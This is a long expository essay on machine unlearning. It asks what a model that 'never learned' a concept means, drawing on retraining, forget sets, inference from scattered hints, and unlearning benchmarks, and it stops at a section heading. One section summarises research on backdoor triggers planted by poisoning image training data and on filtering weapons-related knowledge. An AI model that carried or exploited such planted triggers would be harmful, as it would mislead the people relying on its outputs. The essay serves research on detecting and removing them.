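# What It Means for an AI Model Never to Have Learned a Concept

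## Training, retraining and the model that never saw the data

Machine unlearning is the part of machine learning that tries to remove the effects of particular training data from a trained model. Its goals are nearly always defined by comparison with a second model, called the reference model. A hospital that has deleted a patient's file wants its diagnostic model to be as it would have been without that patient's data. A laboratory worried about misuse wants a chatbot like one that never learned how to make a nerve agent. Someone could perhaps train the reference model, but usually nobody has. Definitions of "never learned it" differ mainly in which reference model they use.

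### What training produces

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which small research models have millions and commercial ones many billions. The weights start out random, and so do the predictions. Pretraining, the first stage of training, then runs the model over a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, or D for short. For each batch of text the training program computes the loss:

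loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This loss measures how poorly the model predicted T tokens, on average. It is near zero if the model gave a high probability to each token that came next, and large if it did not. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss and takes the next batch. After a hundred thousand steps or more, the weights predict text well and also encode a good deal of grammar, fact and skill. Image generators are trained in much the same way, but they predict, roughly, what a picture looks like under added noise, given its caption.

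This procedure doesn't store each document in a separate place. In *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report for the European data protection authorities, Shrishak (2025) points out that each update builds on all the earlier ones, so an update from one example affects everything after it. Nobody can find the weights in the finished model that belong to page 40,112.

Training also involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the initial weights and the order in which the corpus arrives. With a new seed, the same corpus and code yield a different model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested how different, using Pythia, a family of openly published language models. The researchers trained nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, on the same 300-billion-token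 corpus with the same settings. With the originals, this made fifty models. Accuracy hardly varied with the seed. Only two of the fifty runs stood out from others of their size, and both had sudden jumps in the loss during training. Individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. On multiple-choice science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5, which means that two models with nearly the same accuracy could still disagree on many questions.

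*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models from the same collection using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The models agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", and least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, the finished models were further apart than they had been before any training. A painter's surname or the name of a reagent is a rare noun, so two models that both lack a concept may well differ most in their predictions about that concept.

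These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that the larger ones grew more alike again late in training while the smallest never did. So the effect of the seed probably shrinks with size, though it has not vanished at 3 billion weights. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether preliminary training on artificial data helps a language model, using three seeds for each method. On most kinds of task, the conclusion was the same for all three seeds. On a grammar test, the scores of models without the extra training varied by 1.6 points, and the estimated effect of that training ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed.

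Let A be the training algorithm, including its randomness. Then A(D) is a probability distribution over models, and any actual model trained on D is one draw from it. So neither "the model trained on D" nor "the model trained without the painter" refers to a single model.

### Deleting one person's row

Interest in deleting information from models came from privacy law and computer security. In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that people could in some cases have search results about themselves removed. By that October Google had removed 171,183 links, according to *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, the 2015 paper by Cao and Yang that coined the term "machine unlearning". Cao and Yang wanted systems that would run, after a deletion, "as if the data had never existed". Besides privacy, they were concerned about malware detectors, which attackers can corrupt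 by slipping false examples into the training data, and about annoyance to users. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he had deleted the search.

The law followed in April 2016 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 17 lets people have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds, for instance if they withdraw their consent or the processing was unlawful. There are exceptions for freedom of expression, public health, research and legal claims. The article does not mention models. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, counts this right among the most frequently exercised under the regulation.

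Researchers use a common set of terms for such requests. The forget set, S, is the list of examples whose influence is to be removed. The retain set, D∖S, is the rest of the corpus. Retraining means training a new model from scratch on the retain set, which is equivalent to drawing a new sample from A(D∖S). Unlearning means changing the existing model so that it resembles a reference model, using fewer resources than retraining.

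Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, gave the simplest case a precise form. One of them had received an email from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people, saying that some participants had withdrawn and that researchers should stop using their data. Suppose a model has learned to diagnose a disease from n patients, and patient i withdraws. A deletion operation R takes the data, the trained model and the index i, and returns a new model. Ginart and colleagues require that

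R(D, A(D), i) =ᵈ A(D∖{xᵢ})

where the sign =ᵈ means equality in distribution: any given model is as likely to come out of the deletion as out of retraining on the other n − 1 patients. (Later definitions relax equality to some measured closeness.) Stated this way, the standard can live with random seeds. Shrishak doubts that resemblance to a retrained model is the right test at all, since retraining can itself give different results. The doubt is fair against anyone who compares one unlearned model with one retrained model. It has less force against a comparison of distributions.

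For some models the operation is easy to write down. Take a formula that predicts blood pressure from a patient's age, weight and dose of a drug, fitted by least squares. If xᵢ is the column of measurements for patient i and yᵢ the blood pressure, the fitted weights are

w = (Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ

Each patient contributes one term to each sum. Deleting patient 17 means subtracting x₁₇x₁₇ᵀ from the first sum and x₁₇y₁₇ from the second, then solving again. Rounding aside, the result is exactly the formula that fitting only the other patients would have given. Cao and Yang built their method on this idea, rewriting learning algorithms so that they depend on the data only through a few stored sums. For one malware detector, subtracting a polluted sample took less than a second, while retraining without it took over a day. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine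 Learning Models*, reached the same result for least squares with a one-step correction that is exact there but leaves an error in most other linear models.

In a deep network, what a document contributes to the weights depends on what the weights were when it arrived, and therefore on every document before it, so there is no fixed term to subtract. Ginart and colleagues observe that every learning algorithm allows deletion by retraining, so the whole difficulty is the amount of computation required. A well-known compromise, usually called SISA, splits the corpus into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining on only one shard. SISA has to be in place before training begins, and large language models gain much of their ability from training one network on everything, which SISA does not do.

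Retraining became the "gold standard" because if the training program never touches the examples in S, they cannot have influenced the weights, and nobody needs to measure the finished model to establish this. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that full retraining is widely considered the method most compliant with the GDPR, but that opinions conflict on whether anyone can demand it. Some legal scholars hold that Article 17 gives a basis for demanding it, while the French regulator accepts that a developer may in principle refuse because of the expense.

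For a row in a table, the standard is also exact in another sense, because everything patient 17 contributed is in one row and the other rows describe other people. The retrained model may still predict her blood pressure quite well because she resembles patients whose data remained, and this does not count as a failure under the standard. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that deletion in the classic sense removes only the additional knowledge that came from training on S, so the model keeps whatever it would have learned without S.

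### Removal and suppression

Most of what is now called unlearning suppresses a model's outputs rather than removing what it learned. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates these two aims, both of which had come to be called unlearning. Removal takes away the effect of training data on the model's weights. Suppression stops certain outputs from reaching the user, whatever the weights contain. A filter that blocks answers containing a home address is suppression. Further training that makes a model decline to give the address is also suppression, because it changes the weights but doesn't guarantee that the earlier effect is gone.

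Removing data from training and suppressing what a model can produce are separate aims, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. If a developer deletes every document containing a certain phone number and retrains, the new model may still produce the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like from the remaining documents. A suppressed ability can also come back. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reviews many studies in which a few steps of further training undid current unlearning methods, and concludes that an ability is extremely hard to remove once the pretrained model has it.

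Whether a person needs data removed from training or only suppressed in a model's output depends on the complaint. Someone who never consented to the use of her records objects to the training itself, so suppressing the output does not resolve her complaint. Someone whose old bankruptcy keeps surfacing may care only about what others can find. The European right to be forgotten, as applied to search engines, was closer to suppression. Bogen and colleagues note that the court required Google to keep certain links out of its results but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

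### From records to concepts

As models grew, people wanted to remove more kinds of things from them. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes the shift from small networks trained on photographs of faces to giant language models trained on paywalled, copyrighted, toxic and dangerous text. People began asking to remove a fact, a character or a skill, sometimes giving only a few examples. Triantafillou and colleagues list work on removing the Harry Potter books, artistic styles, toxic language, hidden triggers planted by attackers, and knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Researchers mostly still called this "unlearning" and still used a model that had never trained on the material as the standard.

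Three cases will serve to test what that standard can mean.

The first is the style of a living painter. She finds that an image generator produces pictures in her style and asks for a model that never learned it. She can hand over her own paintings, but Liu notes that artists cannot collect all of their work that is on the internet, let alone other people's adaptations of it.

The second is a well-known person. Liu's example is Joe Biden. The fact that he was president of the United States appears in news articles, books, casual messages and Liu's own essay, so it isn't confined to one row of a dataset. This puts him near the opposite extreme from patient 17, whose case is closer to that of a private citizen with one entry in one database.

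The third is a hazardous technique, such as a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. Here the request comes from the developer or a government, and may not involve anyone's rights over the data. They want the model to be no help to someone who tries to use the technique. Experimenters often work with a harmless stand-in, such as medicine. Rathi and Radford chose it because they could not afford to train models large enough to show measurable skill at the truly dangerous tasks. They tried to keep medical ability from forming while preserving ability in the closely related field of biology, much as a developer might want to remove weapons work and keep the science around it. For their smaller models, they used loss as a proxy for ability, measuring it on medical articles for the ability they wanted to prevent and on biology papers for the ability they wanted to keep. Medicine is an imperfect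 stand-in because it is a vast subject that turns up in all sorts of ordinary writing, whereas a particular laboratory method may appear in only a few dozen papers, so what works for one may not work for the other.

The reference model for patient 17 was easy to define. We let S be her row and drew a model from A(D∖S). It is harder to define a model that never learned about the painter, the president or the pathogen. We must first decide which data belong in S, and then determine whether a model trained on the remaining data would really lack the concept.

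## Why a concept does not pick out one set of documents

Patient 17's data filled one row, but two problems make it hard to list the documents to delete for the painter, the president or the pathogen in a web-scale corpus. Dispersion means that fragments of a concept lie in many documents, most of them about something else. Inferability means that a model or its user can derive the concept from documents that do not state it. A thorough enough search could in principle find every dispersed fragment, but if a concept follows only from several documents taken together, there is no single document for a search to find.

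### French in an English corpus

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a good example of dispersion because its developers had tried to exclude text in other languages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe building its corpus of about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved. They removed pages that were not in English, then tested whether the largest model could translate French when given a few example sentence pairs in the prompt. From French into English it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. That beat several systems designed to learn translation without translated texts, though the best of those scored 33.5. From English into French it scored only 5, slightly worse than substituting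 words one by one.

A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French that had entered the corpus along with the English. This was one part in four thousand of the corpus, and about 500 times less French text than builders of such translation systems normally used. Some of it appeared inside English sentences, next to a translation. One page quoted a Canadian election candidate's French and explained what it meant. On another, a man complained about the word "perfume" and said that he preferred "parfum". Neither page would normally be classified as French, but pages like these are probably where the model learned to translate.

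### What a model can infer during training

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model can learn a fact that none of its training documents states. They imagined a developer deleting every statement of a dangerous fact from a corpus but leaving hints scattered through it. In place of a dangerous fact, they used the identity of an unnamed city.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a finished chat model, by training it further on a small, specialised dataset. Each example gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a label such as "City 50337", which one example placed 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer, and the researchers added noise to the distances. The five hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000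 examples for each. The researchers fine-tuned ten models and then asked them kinds of questions that were absent from the fine-tuning data, with no distances in the prompt and no chance to write out any reasoning. The models correctly named the city behind the label 56% of the time on average. When asked to pick a typical local food from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, they assigned 57% of their probability to the right one.

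The other four tasks were more abstract. Models that had seen only individual input-output pairs from a function with a meaningless name could often write down its definition, even for functions such as x + 883, but they struggled with more complicated formulas. In a parity task, where the model had to work out hidden zeros and ones from whether their sums were odd or even, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values 80% probability on average. Another task used single flips of a biased coin. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence, so no single example could help much. The models' answers were not very accurate, but the researchers could tell from the probabilities they gave which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models did worst on a task in which two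 unnamed functions alternated, where they beat the baseline but were usually wrong.

When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, it essentially failed at the city, coin and parity tasks. So the inference seems to have happened during fine-tuning rather than when the model answered.

Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this where it would matter for safety, because real hints are more complex and lie among a lot of irrelevant text. The experiment also differs from the worry behind it, because GPT-3.5 had already read about Paris in pretraining. It learned from the distances that a new label belonged to a city it already knew a lot about. A developer who deletes a laboratory technique from the training data hopes that the model has no such knowledge to connect the hints to. The function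 tasks come somewhat closer to building a concept from parts, but the model had also learned arithmetic beforehand.

Later work showed that models can infer other kinds of things in this way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites models that were fine-tuned only to make risky choices and could then report that they were risk-takers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes both this result and the unnamed city example as induction, the discovery of a pattern common to many training examples.

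Linking two isolated facts is harder. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, invented people with names like XenoGlimmer and gave them birth years between 1991 and 2010. They fine-tuned models on one person's birth year and on the fact that a second person was born in the same year, then asked when the second person was born. Their main model, with 13 billion weights, was right 5% of the time, the same as guessing among the twenty years. Putting the two facts side by side in the training text raised this to 6%. With both facts in the prompt, the model was right every time. Training it to write out the intermediate steps hardly helped, apparently because it could not work back from the second person to the first.

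The two sets of results are compatible. Knowing where City 50337 is would improve a model's predictions on some 5,000 training examples, so training pushes the weights towards encoding its location. In the data of Hu and colleagues, knowing the second person's birth year would not have improved any prediction. If this difference explains the results, a model is more likely to infer a deleted fact during training when the fact helps to predict a lot of the remaining text. Deleting the statement of a basic principle of chemistry would then be less effective at keeping the model from learning it than deleting one odd laboratory result would be.

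### What a model can work out when someone asks

A model that has not combined two facts during training may still combine them when it answers a question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught several models, including GPT-4o, whom fictional characters had married and where the spouses were born. The models could recall each fact, but they did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where a character's spouse was born. They did well when they could write out the steps. A model with 8 billion weights had some success at answering immediately when one of the two facts came from pretraining. After learning a fictional person's favourite programming language, it could say who had created that language, or give some other fact about it, about 20% of the time. Balesni and colleagues warn that failures in such experiments may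 come from the artificial set-up.

Controlled studies from 2026 still find the limit. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) report that their models could silently combine facts only about people who had already appeared in combined facts during pretraining. The models failed for everyone else, despite 97% accuracy on the single facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found much the same for three existing model designs. Zhang and Chen also built a new design that did the task almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When they trained it to predict every token, as language models are, the ability appeared and then declined.

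Large commercial models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of these two-step questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%, or 60% when meaningless filler followed the question. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (September 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 24 home-made puzzles. In one, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts, and an earlier OpenAI model was right 30% of the time. When the same puzzle started three steps further back, with Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20%. The test was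 informal, and nobody outside the companies can check what these models were trained on. Still, a small model's failure to connect facts is not a good reason to assume that a large one can't.

A model also does not have to answer at once. It can go through many more steps if it is allowed to write out its reasoning. Suppose a model proves a theorem that had been an open problem. Nobody had proved it before, so the model would have produced the proof without training on any document that contained it.

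*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, argues instead that a model cannot generate information absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. This is roughly right for arbitrary facts such as a stranger's phone number, which a model could only guess by luck because nothing else in the corpus implies it. But a model might derive a missing proof from mathematics that the corpus does contain. Hazardous knowledge lies somewhere between these two cases. Bogen and colleagues point out that school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, though knowing a formula is a long way from making the substance. Other steps in a weapons programme may depend on measurements that reasoning cannot replace, so keeping documents that report them out of the corpus could be quite effective.

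### Spiderman and Mickey Mouse

Suppose a developer wants an image generator that never learned about Spiderman and is willing to pay for retraining. Bogen and colleagues describe two ways to get the forget set (the training data to remove) wrong. If the developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman that anyone can find, the corpus still contains photos of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. If the developer also deletes comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human figure, the model will probably be unable to draw Spiderman, but it will also be unable to draw most other things. Many possible sets lie between these two, and Bogen and colleagues regard the choice among them as difficult and perhaps arbitrary. The same problem arises when a private person wants his pictures removed. His portraits clearly belong in the set, but it is less clear whether family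 photographs do, or a stranger's holiday photo with him in the background.

The image generator CommonCanvas comes close to this experiment for Mickey Mouse. It was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, yet when prompted with "Mickey Mouse" it produces images that a court could find substantially similar to the character. The model did not have to infer what Mickey looks like from other material, because people publish photographs from Disney World under free licences, and some of them show him. The rule for what to leave out was clear, but it did not exclude every picture that shows Mickey, so CommonCanvas is an example of dispersion and provides little evidence about inferability.

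Bogen and colleagues argue that a company accused in a copyright trial of copying an artist cannot show that her work wasn't the cause by retraining its model without it and getting the same picture. Copies and imitations of her work may remain in the corpus, and it is very hard to be sure that they don't. Bogen and colleagues are also wary of the reverse argument, in which the artist shows that the retrained model produces a different picture, because two models trained on identical data can also differ.

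### The argument against a single reference model

These cases suggest a general argument:

1. A definition by retraining needs a forget set S, because its reference model is a draw from A(D∖S).
2. A concept does not fix one such set.
3. Different reasonable sets give materially different models.
4. So there is no single "model that was never trained on the concept".

Several distributions of models fit the description "never learned the concept" equally well. Random seeds do not cause this, so averaging over seeds would not reduce the distributions to one.

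Someone could escape the first premise by no longer using retraining to define the goal. A definition based on each document's influence, or on what the finished model can do, would not need a forget set to start from. A smaller change is to keep retraining but edit documents instead of deleting them. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the word "okay" with "chicken" in data from a late stage of training. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens and leave the rest of a document in place. Both methods are more precise than deleting whole documents, but somebody still has to decide which words count and, when replacing them, what to put in their place.

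A regulator could answer the second premise with a rule that S is whatever a certain classifier flags, much as the law sets an age of adulthood. That fixes one set and may be good enough for some purposes, but "never learned it" then means only "never trained on what this classifier flags". CommonCanvas satisfied a rule of that kind. A less arbitrary choice would be the concept set, meaning every example in the corpus that expresses the concept, if there is such a set. This handles dispersion fairly well but inferability badly. In an idealized version of the unnamed city example, five documents each give one exact distance, and any three identify the city but no two do. To block the inference, a developer must delete three documents. All ten ways of choosing them are equally good, and no document belongs in S because of its content alone. Deleting all five would avoid the choice, but the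 same policy applied to toxic molecules would delete school chemistry. It would also make S depend on how well the model reasons, so each more capable model would need a larger forget set.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Nearly every ordinary concept is vague, but this rarely causes confusion. People usually agree on who is bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Similarly, if all the reasonable forget sets led to much the same model, it would not matter which one a developer used.

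The third premise looks true when the sets differ a lot, but it remains open when they differ only in borderline cases. GPT-2 was trained with French pages removed and scored 11.5 on translation. Nobody has trained a version with every French phrase removed as well, but it presumably could hardly translate at all, since the vocabulary of a language is mostly arbitrary and a model can't deduce it from English. A defender of retraining can reply that "all pages in French" was never a reasonable set for the concept of French, only a coarse filter. Reasonable people would disagree about whether to remove "déjà vu", French surnames on English pages, or the sentence about the man who preferred "parfum", and these may make very little difference.

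An experiment could settle it for a given concept. Several groups of annotators would receive the same description of the concept and each draw up a forget set, S₁ to Sₖ, without consulting the others. The researchers would then train a few models with different seeds on each reduced corpus, and a few on the full one, and measure how much of the concept each model has. Writing m(S) for the average score after deleting S, and m(∅) for the average with nothing deleted, two quantities matter:

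spread = maxⱼ m(Sⱼ) − minⱼ m(Sⱼ)

gap = m(∅) − maxⱼ m(Sⱼ)

Suppose the concept is the painter's style, and judges recognize it in 60% of the pictures that the full models produce when asked for it. If the retrained models score between 4% and 7%, depending on the forget set, the spread is 3 points, the gap from the full models is at least 53 points, and the annotators' disagreements matter little. If they score between 4% and 35%, the choice of forget set has a large effect on the outcome. The measure has to be specific to the concept, because overall accuracy would hide this difference, as it hid the disagreements between seeds that van der Wal and colleagues found.

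The spread also has to be distinguishable from random variation in training. Using the same starting checkpoint, data order and seed for each run helps with this, as in the "chicken" experiment, where only the edit to the data differed. Before the edit, starting an answer with "okay" tended to trigger step-by-step reasoning in the model. Afterwards "chicken" did too, so changing one word in the data had a visible effect. But "okay" still triggered this reasoning in a model whose late-stage data no longer contained it.

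Five forget sets with five seeds each would take 25 training runs, plus the runs on the full corpus. That is practical for small models, but the results might not hold for large ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks of Treutlein and colleagues, and a more capable model may learn more about the concept from the same borderline documents. At first this would probably increase the differences between models retrained without different forget sets. With a strong enough model, those differences might shrink again because the model could infer the concept from the documents that remained, whichever set was removed. The retrained models would then be very similar to each other, but also to the models trained on the full corpus, because all of them would have the concept.

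## Deleting every example of the concept

One way to choose a forget set is to include every example of the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues propose this as one of two goals that most researchers call "unlearning". "Untraining" a forget set S means producing a model like a draw from A(D∖S), which is trained on everything except the listed examples. They reserve "unlearning" for the goal of producing a model like a draw from A(D∖S-full), where S-full is the whole concept set. S is then only a sample of S-full, and the algorithm has to remove the effect of the unlisted examples as well. The two goals coincide for patient 17 because her row is all of S-full.

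The names follow the difference between training and learning. Training lowers a model's error on a finite set of examples, while learning means the model also does well on new examples of the same kind. Triantafillou and colleagues want unlearning to generalize too, from the listed examples to others like them.

They illustrate this with a dataset of circles, stars and other shapes, all of which the original model gets right. The forget set contains two circles and one star. A model retrained without these three still gets the two circles right, because it has learned from the many circles that remain. It gets the removed star wrong, because few other stars remain. Untraining should reproduce this result. For unlearning, the reference model has trained on no circles or stars, and it gets all of them wrong while still getting the other shapes right.

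Triantafillou and colleagues state that they are assuming this last result. The assumption is safe for a classifier that was never given the label "circle". A large language model might infer a missing concept from the remaining data, so A(D∖S-full) was certainly never trained on the concept but may still have learned it. They also acknowledge that a partial list of examples does not determine the concept. Two circles and a star could be a sample of "circles and stars" or of "symmetrical shapes", so someone has to specify the concept along with the sample.

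The two goals differ most when the model has memorized nothing in the forget set. Roughly, a model has memorized an example if it would probably have got it wrong without training on it. Suppose the painter hands over 20 of her 2,000 pictures, and the generator would imitate her just as well without those 20. Then A(D∖S) is practically the same as A(D), and the correct way to untrain the pictures is to leave the model alone. The developer would have done what she asked, but the generator would still imitate her as well as before. Reaching A(D∖S-full), by contrast, would take a large change to the model.

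Evidence for one goal may therefore be worthless for the other. A common test is the membership inference attack, which is used to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. If the attack fails on the painter's 20 pictures, that supports the claim that they have been untrained, but the model may still have her style from the other 1,980.

### When the developer finds only part of the set

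Research on corrupted data had already shown how different these two reference models can be. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) considered a developer who discovers after training that someone has tampered with the data, but who can find only some of the altered examples. In one experiment, they added a small pattern of white pixels to 500 images, 1% of the training set, and gave them all the same label. A model trained on this data tends to give that label to any picture with the pattern. They then deleted some of the altered images and retrained. Retraining did not help when they had found less than 80% of the altered images, so about a hundred remaining images were enough to teach the model to link the pattern to the label.

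Selective synaptic dampening takes less compute than retraining and did better. It shrinks the weights that are unusually important for the known bad examples, and it removed the trigger when the developer had found only 10% of those examples. It also lowered accuracy on other images by about nine points in one dataset. It failed completely when the researchers mislabelled half the cats as dogs and half the dogs as cats.

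Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain such differences partly by how regular the corruption is. Random labelling errors have nothing in common, so an error the developer misses does little harm beyond its own image. A trigger is a pattern shared by all the altered images, and a model can learn it from a few of them and apply it everywhere. Their method adds spare neurons to the trained network, steers the corruption into those neurons and then discards them. It gave the right answer on 81% of the corrupted images, against 54% for retraining without the known corrupted images, averaged over three kinds of corruption and discovery rates from 10% to 100%.

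Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, assume that the developer no longer has the training data, only a few examples from elsewhere with the same kind of fault. They train the model briefly on these examples to make the fault worse, then subtract a multiple of the resulting change in its weights from the original weights.

A painter's style is also a regular pattern, so a developer who finds 90% of the painter's pictures may remove much less than 90% of the style. It is hard to tell from these experiments how much less, because they mostly used small image classifiers and a trigger that is about as easy to learn as a pattern can be. The researchers had also altered the images themselves, so they knew exactly what was in S-full, an advantage nobody has with a style.

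### Who decides what belongs

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) found in *LMEnt* that searching for a name is a poor way to find the concept set, even for a well-known person. In one of their examples, a writer may call the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team", then use "Buffalo" in the next paragraph to mean the city. They marked the mentions of more than 7 million people, places and other things in the English Wikipedia by combining Wikipedia's own links with software that works out what names and pronouns refer to. As they retrieved more passages about something, over 97% of the results stayed correct, while with text searches the figure fell as low as 27%. These figures don't account for mentions that the software missed. The software needed five days on eight processors for a text about a thousandth the size of one modern open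 model's training data.

A large developer could afford that, and could probably find most of the passages that mention Joe Biden. It would still have to decide whether to delete an article about a bridge because it mentions that "the president" signed the bill that paid for the bridge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a working substitute for the concept set for hazardous knowledge. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents that come with WMDP, a benchmark of questions about knowledge related to weapons. Their strong filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Their weaker filter added a classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, to review the documents that the key terms had flagged. They used the weaker filter only in the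 final stage of training, where it removed 4.96% of the documents and the strong filter removed 9.36%. Both filters are reasonable attempts to capture the same concept, yet one removed nearly twice as many documents as the other. Both also depended heavily on which documents the makers of WMDP had collected.

The painter's case is even harder, because it isn't clear whose judgement should count. Suppose her teacher painted in much the same way thirty years earlier. If the concept is a certain look, his pictures belong in S-full. If it is her own contribution, his pictures stay in the corpus, and the retrained generator may still produce pictures very much like hers.

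### What to delete and what to put in its place

The definition also leaves open what counts as one example. Rathi and Radford compared deleting whole documents with deleting single tokens in their experiment on medical knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, deleting tokens did less damage to the models' ability in biology. Among their largest models, which had 1.8 billion weights, the one trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth for the one trained without the medical documents. They used different classifiers to find the tokens and the documents, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole difference.

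Deleting tokens also makes it less clear what is in the corpus and what is not. In one version, Rathi and Radford replaced each medical token with a placeholder. In another, they left the medical tokens in the text but excluded the model's predictions of them from the loss. This second model processed every medical article in the corpus but was never trained to predict a medical word, so it is hard to say whether it was "trained on" medicine. Rathi and Radford warn that it may still form some internal representation of those words.

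Deletion also shrinks the corpus. If the training algorithm makes one pass over the data, removing 8% of the text means 8% less training, and the reference model may be slightly worse at everything. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by training their filtered models on some text twice, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. With the weaker filter, they also filled the gap in the final stage with documents that matched the keywords but passed the classifier, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Deleting the same concept set can therefore produce different reference models, depending on what fills the gap. The difference would be negligible for one painter's pictures but might not be for a subject the size of medicine, so anyone who reports a comparison with such a model should say what filled the gap.

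Some abilities have no sensible concept set. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that general abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, may come from many different training examples with no natural subset to delete, and they exclude these from their definition. Nearly every photograph contains edges, so deleting every example that has them would leave almost no corpus. The reference model would be little better than a network with random weights, which lacks every other ability too.

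The pathogen is an intermediate case. The papers that describe the dangerous method could form a fairly clear set. But carrying out the method also requires ordinary laboratory skills, which a model learns from textbooks that the developer wants to keep.

### Concepts defined by test questions

Many researchers write test questions instead of drawing up a concept set. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, found that 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 judged success by two sets of questions, one that the model should now fail and one that it should still answer. Some benchmarks also supply the data to remove. RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people, supplies only their names, so in practice a model counts as having forgotten a celebrity if it fails RWKU's questions about her. The model should also keep what it knows about closely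 related subjects, which assumes that this knowledge can be separated from what it knows about the celebrity. None of the methods tested in the RWKU paper did well at both forgetting the celebrity and keeping the related knowledge.

Researchers can satisfy a definition of this kind without changing the model. TOFU is a benchmark about invented authors, and an author's full name appears in nearly every question or its answer. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that replaces the model's answer with a refusal when it finds a name on the forget list. The filter refused at least 99.7% of the questions about those authors and got every other TOFU question right.

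Another group trained a classifier on the WMDP test questions instead of the documents supplied for unlearning. The testing software put a heading above each question, and only the headings on harmless questions included the word "college", as in "college biology". The classifier had learned to detect that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the headings, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

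Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can reveal failures that the separate question sets miss. Thaker and colleagues put two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about an author to be forgotten and the second about an author to be retained. A model retrained without the first author's data made up an answer to the first question and got the second right. Two of the unlearned models had seemed to work when the questions came one at a time, but when given both together, one refused to answer either and the other answered both correctly.

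Thaker and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should specify the data to remove. They would call the removal of a general topic "censorship" or "alignment" rather than unlearning.

### The case for keeping to a list

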